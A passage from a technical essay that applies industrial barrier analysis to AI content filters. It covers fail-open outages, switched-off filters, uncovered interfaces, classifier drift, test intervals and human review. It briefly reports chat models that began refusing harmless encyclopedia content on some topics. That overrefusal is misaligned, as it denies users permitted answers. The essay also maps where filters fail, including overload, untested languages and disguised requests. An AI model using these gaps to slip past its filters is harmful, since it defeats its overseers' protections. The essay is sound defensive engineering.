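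Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, with filters for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, if the filtering system is down or can't finish in time, the request "still completes without content filtering". The response carries status code 200, the standard web code for success. In Microsoft's example, the field for why the reply ended is set to "length", which also appears on replies that have passed the filters. The only sign that filtering failed is an error object in the filter results, with the message "The contents are not filtered".

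Azure's filter therefore fails open by default. Microsoft advises customers to check for the error object, and a customer can make the filter fail closed by withholding every reply that contains one. That check belongs inside the barrier on the bow tie because it supplies the "decide" and "act" elements during an outage. Software that checks only the status code cannot detect that the filter was absent.

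The customer should test the check by simulating an outage and confirming that the application withholds the reply. Microsoft's *Content filtering*, an October 2024 version of the documentation, describes the same behaviour but puts the error in a field called `content_filter_result`, while the newer version calls it `content_filter_results`. Software that looks for the wrong name would find no error and pass the reply. Vendors can also change a filter's behaviour without announcing it. An application that displays text as it arrives also has to hold the text back until it has the filter results.

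### Switched off or set to annotate

Azure customers can also deliberately weaken or remove the filters. According to Microsoft's *Configure content filters*, any customer can change the severity at which the four main filters block content. The default is medium, and a customer who raises it to high lets through everything rated medium. Customers need Microsoft's approval to turn these filters partly or fully off, or to use "annotate only", which returns the filter's labels with each reply but blocks nothing. Only "managed customers" may apply for approval, and Microsoft is not accepting new customers into that group.

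The approval process is a degradation control because it keeps customers from disabling the barrier, but it covers only part of the system. Any customer can switch off the "prompt shield", a classifier that detects attempts to make the model break its rules. A second shield, against malicious instructions hidden in documents, is off by default. An analyst who sees "prompt shields" in a list of Azure's features can't assume that either is switched on.

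Checking the settings page isn't enough either, because a customer's software can name a different filter configuration in the header of an individual request, which overrides the one attached to the model. If the header names a configuration that doesn't exist, Azure returns an error, so a typing mistake is easier to notice than an outage.

A filter can also be enabled without blocking anything. Microsoft's template for creating filters has separate "enabled" and "blocking" switches for each one. The sample settings enable a filter for copyrighted code but leave its blocking off. Anyone who checks only that the filter is enabled would credit it as a barrier, even though it detects the code without blocking it.

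People often have good reasons for switching a safeguard off, but sometimes it stays off when nothing else protects against the consequences, as when Uber disabled the factory-fitted emergency braking in its test car. Microsoft lets police investigators and content moderators, who need to work with violent material, turn off harmful content protection in its Copilot assistant if an administrator has allowed it. The protection stays off for the rest of that conversation and comes back on when a new one starts. A similar reset would be useful in any bypass, because it limits how long the protection stays off if someone forgets to restore it.

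### Filters that never covered the path

Azure's filters don't apply to audio models such as Whisper, which turns speech into text. As of 2024, Microsoft had trained and tested the four main text filters on eight languages: English, German, Japanese, Spanish, French, Italian, Portuguese and Chinese. It told customers that quality might vary in other languages and that they should do their own testing. The filters still run on a message in Swahili, for example, but a miss rate measured in English doesn't show how well they work in Swahili.

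Sometimes a filter is missing from a path that the customer thought it covered. In *Azure AI Foundry (Classic) Content Filters not working*, a post on Microsoft's support forum, Klymok (2025) reported attaching a filter to a model and using that model in an agent, a program that carries out tasks for the user. The agent's answers appeared unfiltered. A Microsoft forum moderator replied that the filter worked in direct tests of the model but not when an agent called it, and that the setup was probably correct. This is a moderator's diagnosis, not official documentation, but it points to a common weakness in testing. Developers who only test the model directly can't tell whether the filter works when users reach the model through an agent.

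Anthropic disclosed a much larger gap in August 2026. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) recounts the company's risk report. Anthropic first deployed models with filters against biological weapons in May 2025. Until April 2026, those filters did not run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms, where contractors chat with models and rate the answers. Roughly 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but many vendors' checks could not have stopped even unsophisticated attackers.

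A setting meant only for internal use had switched off the blocking. It had also switched off the logging, so nobody could find the affected exchanges without going back to the raw transcripts. Anthropic later had its model Claude Sonnet 5 search every message those people had sent, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from deliberate attack exercises, and 62 came from neither. That is a small number out of 133 million, although the search also had a miss rate. Anthropic acknowledged that an attacker could probably have got a job with one of the vendors.

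An overall average would have hidden this gap. If the invented chatbot had handled 133 million unfiltered exchanges in eleven months, they would have made up about 4% of its traffic. With demands spread evenly, the filter's PFD would be 0.088, which still meets the tenfold convention. But for 50,000 people u would be 1, and the filter should get no credit. The analyst should give such an interface its own path on the bow tie, especially since anyone trying to get around the filter has a strong reason to use it.

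Other companies may have similar gaps in safeguards for the models they use internally. In *'We can't trust them completely'*, Gioino (2026) reports the view of researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning that in many cases "internal safeguards have not been deployed". A bow tie of the public product doesn't cover internal use.

### A dispute over election answers

Outsiders who test a chatbot may not know which safeguards were active. Before the American elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good asked seven AI services common questions from voters. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that 13.9% of October's answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, including one in three of those from Anthropic's Claude.

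The broadcaster NPR covered the results in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026). *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) summarizes NPR's story and includes a response from Anthropic's spokesperson. The spokesperson said that some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active because IFPG had done part of its research through an API, the interface developers use to connect their own software to a model. IFPG replied that it had separately compared Claude's answers through the API and on the web and found them comparable.

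Anthropic's explanation is plausible, because companies have long treated chatbots and APIs differently. Proof News' *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises* reports that Meta and Google gave much the same explanation to testers before an earlier election. Anthropic said then that it would add election safeguards to the Claude chatbot first and hoped to improve controls in the API later. In an earlier post on election policy, Anthropic listed prompt changes for claude.ai and audits of customers' uses for the API. An audit may lead to a closed account, but it doesn't change an answer a voter has already read.

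Neither side's account supports crediting the safeguards on this path. If they were inactive on the API, every product another company builds on it also lacks them, unless that company adds its own. If IFPG's comparison is sound, the safeguards on the web made little visible difference to accuracy. The comparison's reliability depends on how many questions it covered and whether the web answers came from the same weeks as the API answers. A test that used both interfaces for every question would have settled the matter, and a developer who wants to credit a safeguard should run one.

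### Recording absence on the bow tie

Johnson and colleagues reproduce a set of colour-coded ratings from the CCPS/EI guidance for a barrier's current condition. Green means effective, yellow partially effective, red not effective and white no data. Black, an optional subdivision of red, means deactivated. The ratings apply to a learned filter as follows.

| State of the filter | Rating | Reason |
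|---|---|---|
| Down at the moment, with replies passing | Not effective | It is not available |
| Running, but 2% of replies time out | Partially effective | It works below its intended level |
| Switched off, or set to annotate only | Deactivated | Someone's choice has removed the action |
| Required by company policy, but missing from this interface | Deactivated | The local system lacks a standard barrier |
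| Running in a language that nobody has tested | No data | Nobody knows how well it works |
| Nobody records whether it ran | No data | Nobody knows whether it was there |

Johnson and colleagues say in a footnote that a barrier can be rated "deactivated" when corporate standards require it but the local system lacks it. The rating can therefore cover an interface that never had the filter, and it fits Anthropic's feedback platforms well. If no policy requires the filter on an interface, the analyst should omit it from that path of the bow-tie.

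The optional black rating is worth using for filters because it distinguishes those that were switched off from those that crashed, which would otherwise both be red. An engineer can repair a crashed filter and turn its box green again, but a switched-off filter will stay off until someone with authority reverses the decision.

Analysts are most likely to neglect the "no data" rating, because when nobody records that a filter is missing, it looks the same as a filter that works well. Before April 2026, someone who drew a bow tie for Anthropic's feedback platforms would probably have coloured the filters green because they had performed well elsewhere. White, for "no data", would have been accurate for an interface with no records, and it would have prompted somebody to check. Even a dashboard that updates automatically shows only the condition at the last update, as Johnson and colleagues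 warn. A filter that skips one reply in 50 can be green at every update, so the diagram should also give the share of traffic that went unfiltered.

### Failing open or failing closed

Johnson and colleagues suggest that staff at a plant with degraded barriers ask whether it is safe to continue or the operation should shut down, and whether temporary extra barriers would allow it to continue. Plant managers can discuss these questions in a meeting, but a chatbot's software has to act within seconds, so the developer must answer them in advance.

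Hollnagel's requirement that active barriers be fail-safe favours failing closed, but the drawbacks of doing so are easy to underestimate. The table compares the options for a day on which the chatbot's filter can't check 2% of messages. The backup is a smaller classifier that takes over when the main one times out. It has a miss rate of 30% and a false alarm rate of 2%.

| Setting | Harmful replies that reach users | Harmless messages blocked |
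|---|---|---|
| Filter always available | 50 | 49,995 |
| Fail open | 69 | 48,995 |
| Fail closed | 49 | 248,975 |
| Fail over to the backup | 55 | 52,995 |

Failing closed stops 20 more harmful replies than failing open, but it also blocks about 200,000 more harmless messages, or 10,000 for each harmful reply stopped. A developer may well accept that trade-off for instructions that could help someone kill many people, but it would be absurd for rude language. One filter service often handles both, so the developer should be able to choose whether it fails open or closed for each kind of harm.

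The backup looks attractive here because it recovers most of the protection at little cost, even though it is a poor classifier. It has to run on separate servers, or the overload that stops the main filter may stop it too. The developer also has to measure the backup's miss rate on the demands that time out. If those are mostly long, disguised requests, the miss rate could be higher than 30%.

An attacker who overloads the filter gets unfiltered replies if it fails open, and can make the chatbot unusable for everyone else if it fails closed. Limiting how much each user can send helps in both cases.

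Failing closed has another drawback that the table leaves out. Staff who see a filter block 200,000 harmless messages in a day are under pressure to switch it off until someone fixes it, and a temporary bypass can easily become permanent. The lost answers may also be spread unevenly across users. In IFPG's test, 32% of Spanish questions about voting ended in a refusal, an error or no answer, against 14% for the same questions in English. The figures don't separate filter failures from the rest, but a service that withholds more answers in one language helps speakers of that language less, even if every withheld answer counts as safe.

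### Finding an absence that nobody reports

Users complain when a filter fails closed, but a chatbot whose filter has failed open seems to work perfectly, so the developer has to check for the failure.

The basic check is to compare the number of replies sent with the number the filter recorded. The chatbot sends 10 million replies a day, not counting those it blocks, and each should have a score and a recorded decision. If the filter has recorded only 9.8 million, 200,000 replies went unchecked. The count of replies sent should come from a system that doesn't depend on the filter, such as billing records. In Anthropic's case, one setting disabled both the blocking and the log, so a count taken from the log would have left out the affected traffic.

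The developer should make the comparison separately for each product, interface and language, because a small interface with no filter barely changes the total. Billing records also help, because they may include an interface that the safety team has forgotten.

Counting flags is a weaker check. The chatbot's filter normally flags 50,945 messages a day, and ordinary changes in traffic could easily hide a 2% loss, or about 1,000 flags. A filter set to annotate only would still flag the usual number while blocking nothing. The developer therefore needs to record how many replies the software withheld and, for Azure's filter, how many arrived with the error object.

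Counts can't confirm that the software withheld what it recorded as blocked, so it is worth sending test messages as well. These are requests that the filter is known to catch, sent through the same interface that users have. A single test message will reveal a filter that is switched off, but occasional time-outs take longer to find. If the filter is absent for 2% of messages at random, the developer needs 149 tests for a 95% chance that at least one gets through:

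1 − 0.98^149 = 0.951

At one test an hour, that takes about six days. The tests should be spread in proportion to traffic, since a schedule that runs only at night could miss every time-out during the evening rush.

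## Auditability: performance standards and tests for filters that drift

Hourly test messages and reply counts can show that the chatbot's filter is running, but not that it still catches 95% of harmful replies, the rate the developer measured before launch on the demands available then. To be auditable under the CCPS/EI rule, the filter needs written limits for its performance in use and regular tests that it could fail.

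### What goes into a performance standard

Offshore operators write down these limits in performance standards, which in Britain are part of the safety regime that followed Piper Alpha. *Assurance and Verification Practitioner's Guide* (Richardson and Bowker) lists the usual five headings: functionality, availability, reliability, survivability and interaction. *Control measures and performance standards* (2025), from the Australian offshore regulator NOPSEMA, has nearly the same list but splits interaction into dependency (what the measure relies on) and compatibility (how it affects everything around it).

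NOPSEMA suggests starting with an aim, because a detector that must find any gas needs different limits from one that must find gas concentrated enough to burn. The limits should be measurable; for example, the pressure in a production system must fall to 6.5 bar within 12 minutes.

The headings need some interpretation for a learned filter. The miss rate belongs under functionality, and breakdowns belong under reliability. NOPSEMA illustrates the difference between reliability and availability with a maintenance crew that gets faster at repairing a recurrent fault. The equipment is available more of the time but breaks down just as often. Survivability offshore means continuing to work during a fire or explosion. For a filter, the nearest equivalent is continuing to work during a surge of requests, or recovering after users start to share a way around it.

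Richardson and Bowker, of the engineering consultancy Atkins, also separate design standards from operational ones. For a fire pump, the design standard specifies how much water it must deliver, and the operational standard specifies how the crew will keep checking that it does. They found operators still using unaltered design standards in service, in at least one case for several years. A developer who treats the launch test report as the filter's performance standard makes the same mistake.

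### A performance standard for the chatbot's output classifier

The aim of this sample standard is to stop replies that contain seriously harmful instructions from reaching the user. It covers the classifier, its threshold and the blocking software. The owner is the safety engineering manager, who has the authority to restrict the chatbot. A tester from outside the team that trains the classifier runs the checks. The hourly test messages are called "canaries".

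| Heading | Limit | Check | Action if the limit is broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionality: misses | At most 38 of 500 fresh demands get through; warning level at 33 | Every three months | At 33, start retraining. At 39, withdraw the barrier's credit and restrict the affected subjects until a retest passes |
| Functionality: false alarms | At most 0.7% of messages flagged | Daily count | Label a sample of the flags; change the threshold only after a retest |
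| Availability | At most 1% of replies unfiltered on any interface | Daily comparison of replies sent with decisions recorded | Switch to the backup classifier |
| Reliability | At most two outages a month longer than five minutes; every canary blocked | Outage log; hourly canaries | Call out an engineer for a missed canary; find the cause of repeated outages within a week |
| Survivability | Availability limit holds at three times average traffic; a reported bypass closed within 24 hours | Load test and bypass drill every six months | Limit requests per user; restrict the affected subject |
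| Interactions | No change of main model, classifier, threshold, labelling policy or blocking software without a retest | Monthly review of change records | Reverse the change, or rate the filter "no data" until it passes |

The limit of 38 misses in 500 demands comes from the tenfold convention. A filter with a true miss rate of 10% would have less than a 5% chance of missing 38 or fewer. The tester sends the demands through the live system, so a time-out counts as a miss. The warning level follows NOPSEMA's advice to keep normal operating limits safely inside the critical ones.

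NOPSEMA lists several common weaknesses in performance standards, including having no link to what happens after a breach. However, Richardson and Bowker discourage putting detailed decision rules in the standard itself, because the rules clutter it and cover only a few events. The table therefore gives only the first step after a breach, and the full procedure belongs in a separate document.

A clear limit also prevents arguments about whether a fault matters. In an example from NOPSEMA's *Damage, loss or removal of a technical or other control measure* (2025), one of two firewater pumps fails to start during a weekly test. Either pump can supply all the water needed, but the performance standard requires both to be available at all times, so the facility no longer meets it.

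### How proof tests work on hardware

The tank's automatic trip may sit unused for years, and a seized valve shows no sign of the fault until the tank overfills. Engineers look for such faults with verification tests, which the process industries call proof tests. IEC 61511, the process industry's version of IEC 61508, defines a proof test as a periodic test for dangerous hidden failures, so that a repair can restore the system to an "as new" condition or as close to it as is practical (quoted in Green and Bell, 2017, *Proof Testing*). For example, a crew might close a subsea valve every three months, time the closure and measure the leakage.

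Hidden failures become more likely the longer nobody looks for them. For a single device, the average PFD is approximately:

average PFD = λT / 2

Here λ is the rate of dangerous hidden failures and T is the time between tests. The formula divides by two because a failure occurs, on average, halfway between tests. Green and Bell's example is a safety function with 1.6 such failures per million hours. Its average PFD is 0.7% with a test every year, 1.4% with a test every two years, and 7% with a test every ten years. Moving from yearly tests to tests every two years lowers the function from SIL 2 to SIL 1.

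The formula assumes that the test finds every hidden failure. HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry* explains why real tests often don't. Some parts, such as canisters of explosion-suppressing powder, can't be tested without destroying them, and others can't be tested in the usual way while the plant is running. Undetected failures accumulate. In another of Green and Bell's examples, a yearly test finds only half of the hidden failures, and the average PFD after ten years is more than five times what it would be with a perfect test.

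### Why a classifier can pass the same test for ever

NOPSEMA distinguishes sudden failures, such as an emergency generator that won't start, from gradual decline, such as marine growth on a pump's impeller. Drift is also a gradual decline, but an inspector would find nothing wrong with the filter itself. Its parameters are fixed and it gives the same text the same score, so its miss rate on the launch test set stays at 5%.

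Meanwhile the demands change. In the earlier example, the filter missed 1% of familiar demands and 41% of unfamiliar ones, which made up a tenth of the total. Suppose their share grows by 2.5 percentage points a month as users learn new ways to phrase requests. The overall miss rate then rises by one point a month. After five months, 225 of the 1,000 daily demands are unfamiliar:

775 × 0.01 + 225 × 0.41 ≈ 100 misses, or 10%

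The old test set still contains 10% unfamiliar demands, so it still gives 5%.

What counts as harmful can change too. If the developer extends the policy to cover a new kind of instructions, the old test set's labels are out of date. Green and Bell require engineers who discover a faulty test instrument to recheck the equipment they tested with it. A classifier's test instrument is its labelled test set, so if the labels are wrong, every result that depended on them may be wrong too.

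A passed test also gives less assurance about a classifier than about a valve. In Green and Bell's model, a perfect proof test returns the PFD to zero, because the valve has just worked or someone has just repaired it. But a classifier that passes with a 7% miss rate still misses 7% of demands the next day.

Retraining doesn't necessarily restore a classifier to "as new" condition. The review *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) cites a warning that moderation models can suffer "catastrophic forgetting", in which learning new material destroys older abilities. Rerunning the old test set after each retraining can help detect this.

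### Evidence that deployed filters change

Perspective API is a widely used service for rating the toxicity of text. The same review cites a 2023 study by Pozzobon, which found that the service's scores varied so much between evaluation periods that the ranking of the language models under test changed.

Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, built a system that automatically repeats the same test on fixed versions of 3,121 Wikipedia pages about 421 social issues. Every week it submits the pages to OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a classifier that other companies can use, and every two weeks it asks several chat models to repeat the text. In August 2025, GPT-4.1 began refusing far more content related to Israel, and in early September GPT-5 began refusing content about medication abortion. Dai and colleagues had seen no announcement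 of either change.

Because the pages stay the same, new wording by users can't explain these changes. But both examples are refusals by chat models, not decisions by the moderation classifier. Encyclopedia articles are also mostly harmless, so the results are better evidence about false alarms than about misses.

A customer may notice such a change only by accident. *Content Filter Severity Downgrade* (Lee, 2026), a January 2026 post on Microsoft's support forum, reported that Azure's filter had changed its ratings although the customer, LG Electronics, had not changed its settings. The filter had previously blocked two harmless questions in Korean, one about IT news and one about news from Yemen, as "high" severity violence, but now rated them "low" and let them through. Lee asked whether the filter had become more accurate or less sensitive, and whether Microsoft kept a history of changes.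 A Microsoft forum moderator supplied filter settings that blocked sensitive prompts and reported the case resolved, but did not confirm or explain a change to the filter's model.

For these two questions, the new ratings look like an improvement, but they don't show whether the filter also became more lenient towards violent requests. A customer could have found out by regularly running a fixed set of harmful and harmless messages through the filter.

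Changes to the main model may affect classifiers that read its internal activity, such as the probe that Cunningham and colleagues tested. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, trained simple toxicity classifiers on embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a language model represents a text. They then added small random disturbances to the embeddings to imitate a model update. The classifiers fell from good performance to chance, but their average confidence dropped by only 14%, so monitoring confidence would have revealed little of the failure. Sahoo and colleagues didn't test a real update, and they acknowledge that one may alter the embeddings differently. The experiment therefore supports retesting classifiers after an update, but it doesn't reliably predict how much their performance would fall.

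None of this shows how fast a deployed filter's miss rate rises, so the rise of one point a month in the chatbot example is an assumption.

### Choosing the test interval

With a steady rise, the average miss rate between tests is the starting rate plus half the increase. For a six-month interval:

5% + (6 × 1%) / 2 = 8%

The average miss rate is below the 10% limit, but the filter exceeds that limit after five months and misses 11% of demands by the time of the test. An analyst who checked only the average could accept a ten-month interval, by the end of which the filter would miss 15% of demands. The limit should therefore apply to the miss rate at the end of the interval.

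The interval between tests also has to leave time for a repair. If labelling, retraining and retesting take six weeks, the miss rate will have reached 12.5% by the time a problem found at six months is fixed. With a test every three months, the tester finds a miss rate of about 8%, and the new version arrives just in time, when the old one's rate has reached 9.5%.

This is why the sample standard has a warning level. At a true miss rate of 8%, a test of 500 demands produces 39 or more misses only about 60% of the time, but it reaches the warning level of 33 about 90% of the time. When the true rate is still 5%, about 7% of tests give a false warning. If a test does not detect the rise to 8%, the filter's miss rate will have reached 11% by the next test.

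If a company might prepare for a test, the test's timing should be unpredictable. *A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring* (2026) simulated audits of content moderation in which performance drifted. Randomly scheduled audits detected the drift after an average of 1.3 rounds, compared with 2.0 for regularly scheduled audits and 5.0 for a single audit. The simulation's settings were not estimated from real platforms' records, so the ranking of the schedules is more informative than the numbers.

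### Fresh demands, canaries and retests

The 500 demands in each test must be new to the classifier and resemble the requests users currently make. Recent red-team attempts, reported bypasses and new kinds of request are good sources. An item no longer counts as new once the developer has trained on it.

The mix matters as much as the novelty. If only 10% of the new items are unfamiliar in form, the result will be 5% again. The developer can estimate the current mix from the harmful replies that the filter catches. After five months these would include about 767 familiar demands and 133 unfamiliar ones a day, so the unfamiliar share would appear to be 15%. Dividing each number by the filter's catch rate for that group corrects this:

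767 / 0.99 ≈ 775 familiar

133 / 0.59 ≈ 225 unfamiliar

The correction works only for kinds of demand that the filter sometimes catches. A kind that it always misses never appears among the flags.

Canaries reveal breakdowns and unannounced changes to the filter, but not drift in the demands on it, because a filter that caught a message in January will still catch it in December if nobody has changed the filter. They are more sensitive if the developer records their scores and includes some that score near the threshold. If the threshold is 0.5, a vendor's update might lower one canary's score from 0.55 to 0.45, so that the filter no longer blocks it, while a canary that scored 0.99 would still be blocked.

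A change to the system requires an immediate new test, even if none is scheduled. A new main model may word its harmful replies differently, a higher threshold lets more of them through, and a new policy requires new labels. Ringstad and colleagues similarly conclude that qualification of industrial AI has to continue over the whole life cycle, because some applications may not keep the performance level at which a company qualified them.

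### Looking for misses in live traffic

Fresh test items reflect what the developer thinks users are asking. A random sample of unflagged replies, labelled by people, doesn't depend on that judgement and can reveal kinds of harm that nobody thought to test for. It measures the miss rate poorly, though, because demands are rare.

The chatbot's filter passes about 9.95 million messages a day, of which 50 are misses, or about one in 200,000. Reviewers who label 10,000 of these messages can expect to find 0.05 misses, or 0.1 if the miss rate doubles to 10%. About 95% of such samples would contain no misses before the increase and about 90% would contain none after it, so a sample without misses is almost no evidence that the filter still works.

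A sample of 2 million messages would contain about 10 misses before the rise and 20 after it, which is usually enough to detect the rise. But at 30 seconds a message, one person would need more than eight years of full-time work to label them. Somebody also has to check every apparent miss again, because reviewers make mistakes. If they wrongly mark one harmless reply in 1,000 as harmful, a sample of 10,000 will contain about ten false discoveries.

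The developer can learn more from the same work by sampling replies that scored just below the threshold. Suppose half of the daily misses score between 0.3 and 0.5, along with 50,000 harmless replies. A sample of 10,000 from this range would contain about five misses, or about ten if the number of misses doubled. Four weekly samples would contain about 20 or 40, a clear difference. Some random sampling of the low scores still helps, because a disguise that works very well produces a low score.

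### Alarms that need no labels

Labelling is slow, so researchers have looked for signs of drift in the classifier's own scores. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) notes that a fall in accuracy from 95% to 80% gives no error signal until labels arrive. Leong's monitor compares the distribution of the latest 100 or 200 scores with an earlier reference sample and raises an alarm when the two differ too much. It detected 87% of the changes in the experiment, with an average delay of about 40 items for the 100-score window.

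These were large changes, from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones. On the chatbot, a doubling of the miss rate would alter the scores of about 50 replies among 10 million, too few for such a monitor to detect. Leong also found that mixed traffic like that of a real service raised the false alarm rate more than fivefold unless the monitor was recalibrated. Conversely, a school holiday could change the scores without affecting the miss rate. *DriftGuard* (2026), a study of toxicity moderation, makes the same general point that a statistically detectable shift does not always make moderation less safe.

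Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, monitor something closer to what the developer wants to know. They add a layer that estimates whether each of the classifier's decisions is correct, and they detect drift from changes in those estimates. In one test, the method detected all ten injected attack campaigns, each involving a category of harm excluded from the layer's training. In a related test, most drift episodes required only an update to the added layer, within a fixed labelling budget, without retraining the classifier.

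A deliberate campaign may be easier to notice than a slow rise among messages that make up only one in 10,000. For the chatbot, it is sensible to bring the next test forward when either alarm goes off. Scheduled tests should still run when there is no alarm.

### What AI companies commit to in writing

Many leading AI companies publish safety frameworks, which are policies on how they will manage catastrophic risks from their models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scores twelve of these against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether the framework sets a measurable threshold for safeguards against misuse. The paper's example is that fewer than 1% of attempts to bypass the safeguards may succeed.

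No company scored above 10% on that criterion, where 10% means the framework barely acknowledges the subject. Companies scored higher for describing their goals in words. OpenAI, for example, scored 75% for distinguishing between resisting attacks, monitoring use and restricting access to trusted users.

Commitments to check that safeguards keep working were also weak. Anthropic and OpenAI scored highest, at 43%, and six companies scored 10% or less. Anthropic promised to specify in advance what evidence would show that a system was within the accepted range of risk, and to review its performance "on a reasonable cadence". That resembles a performance standard, but it sets no limit or review interval. Ten of the twelve companies scored 10% or less on letting outsiders repeat the tests of their safeguards.

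Stelling and colleagues assessed documents rather than practice. A company may have stricter limits that it doesn't publish, but an outside auditor can't hold it to those. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy that Stelling and colleagues had assessed.

The wording has legal consequences too. California's SB-53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what counts as a violation. A regulator could prove that a company had skipped a quarterly test or let through more than 38 of 500 demands, but it would be much harder to prove that its reviews had not followed "a reasonable cadence".

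## Human review that depends on the classifier

The chatbot's software withholds every reply that the classifier flags, including 49,995 harmless ones a day. To let the harmless ones through, the developer could have people read each flagged reply and withhold only those they judge harmful. The classifier and the review team would together form one barrier, though an analyst might draw them as two. That barrier can let through more harmful replies than the classifier did alone.

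### Why the failure rates don't multiply

Suppose the reviewers rightly uphold 90% of true flags, and the software withholds nothing without their decision. The classifier flags 950 of the 1,000 daily demands, and the reviewers uphold 855 of those:

1,000 × 0.95 × 0.9 = 855 stopped

1,000 − 855 = 145 passed

The 145 harmful replies that get through consist of 50 that the classifier missed and 95 that the reviewers wrongly cleared. The barrier's PFD is 0.145 and its risk reduction factor is about 7, so it no longer meets the convention of a tenfold reduction.

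An analyst who counts two independent barriers would instead predict 5:

1,000 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 5 passed

That would be correct if the classifier blocked its 950 automatically and the reviewers caught 45 of the 50 it missed. But the reviewers never see those 50. As in a cascade of two filters, a demand gets through if either stage fails. If m is the classifier's miss rate and h is the share of true flags that reviewers wrongly clear, then:

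PFD = m + (1 − m) × h

The result can never be lower than m or h. Even a classifier with a miss rate of 1% would only lower the PFD to 0.109, because the reviewers would still clear a tenth of what it caught. With the present classifier, the reviewers would have to uphold at least 94.7% of true flags for the barrier to achieve a tenfold reduction.

### 425 hours of reading a day

The classifier flags 50,945 messages a day. Reading them at 30 seconds each takes about 425 hours. A reviewer who reads for six hours a shift can review 720 flags, so the developer needs about 71 reviewers every day, including weekends. Each of them will see about 13 real demands per shift.

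The 90% figure assumes enough reviewers. If only 50 come to work and the software releases whatever they haven't read in time, they review 71% of the flags. They then stop about 604 demands and 396 get through, even though each reviewer is as accurate as before.

*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) finds a similar shortage in a simulation of large platforms' review systems. Under conservative assumptions, the number of reviewers that platforms report is too small to achieve high moderation rates. It also finds that about half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% of classifier scores, so reviewers who start with the highest scores will find far more of them than those who read in order of arrival. On the chatbot, however, reviewing in score order would leave the best-disguised requests until last.

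### What process safety credits to an operator

Engineers have long faced the same question about people who respond to alarms, such as the operator who closes the inlet when the tank's high-level alarm sounds. *Benchmarking Industry Practices for the Use of Alarms As Safeguards* (2013) reports that some companies gave alarms no credit, while others allowed a risk reduction factor of up to 100.

HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* treats the sensor, the alarm, the operator's response and the equipment the operator uses as a single safety function. In the document's lower class, the whole function can reduce risk by a factor of up to 10. A company that claims more has to meet the standard for automatic safety systems. The reviewers' 90% would therefore not count as a factor of 10 on top of the classifier's factor of 20, because the classifier is the sensor in the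 same function.

Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026), in *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs (beyond administrative controls)*, also limit the credit to a factor of 10. They say a written procedure and a training programme are not enough to earn it. A company can assume a PFD of 0.1 only if the operator has at least 15 minutes, has explicit instructions, doesn't need to coordinate with others and can see whether the action worked. Otherwise it has to calculate the PFD from the working conditions or test the operators.

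The preferred test is a drill. At chemical plants in Malaysia, Canada and the United States, supervisors handed randomly chosen operators a card describing an alarm and timed their response. All 98 drills succeeded, with average times of 2 to 7 minutes against limits of 10 to 30 minutes. Together, these results support a failure rate of at most about 3%. But the drills covered 12 different tasks, with 5 to 12 drills each, and claiming a tenfold risk reduction for any one task requires 29 drills without a failure. Bridges and colleagues argue that companies can pool results from similar tasks. The drills also did not test whether an operator would notice the alarm.

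The chatbot's reviewers meet some of the conditions for credit and fail others.

| Condition | The chatbot's reviewers |
|---|---|
| Enough time to notice, decide and act | Only if the software holds the reply, and users expect an answer within seconds |
| A clear signal | Weak: only 1.9% of flags mark a real demand |
| Instructions, training and drills | Achievable for familiar requests, using known harmful replies as drills |
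| No need to diagnose a new kind of fault | Not met when a disguise is new to the reviewers |
| Capacity | About 425 hours of reading a day |
| Visible result | Met if the software confirms that it withheld the reply |

The time condition is hard to meet. Bridges and colleagues allow five minutes for the decision alone, even for an unambiguous alarm on a simple process. The reviewers get 30 seconds to read and decide. Judging a short text is often easier than working out why a pressure is rising, but a long chemistry answer may well need the five minutes. At five minutes each, reviewing one day's flags would take over 4,200 hours.

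Monotony also makes errors more likely, by a factor of five in their scoring table when a boring task needs full attention for more than 45 minutes. Extreme stress has the same multiplier. A reviewer who reads 120 flags an hour to find two real demands seems to fit the description of a boring task. Bridges and colleagues give no credit for responses that require someone to diagnose a novel fault, so an analyst should not assume that reviewers will recognise demands disguised in new ways.

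### Automation bias and rare events

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that this bias leads people to overlook problems that a system doesn't flag and to follow its wrong advice.

These two errors affect the chatbot differently. A reviewer who follows wrong advice upholds a false flag, which deprives a harmless user of an answer but lets nothing dangerous through. If reviewers upheld every false flag, the barrier would work like automatic blocking, and the developer would have paid for 425 hours of reading without any benefit. The problems that the system doesn't flag are the 50 missed replies, which no reviewer can catch because they never reach the queue.

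Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, measured how readily people accept wrong suggestions. They had 2,784 American participants check carbon dioxide figures, presented as an AI system's suggestions, against tables from company reports. Participants who had to correct each figure they rejected accepted more wrong ones. People who were sceptical of AI found more errors than those who favoured it, and a bonus for accuracy had no consistent effect. So if reviewers have to write a justification to uphold a flag but can clear one with a click, they will probably clear too many.

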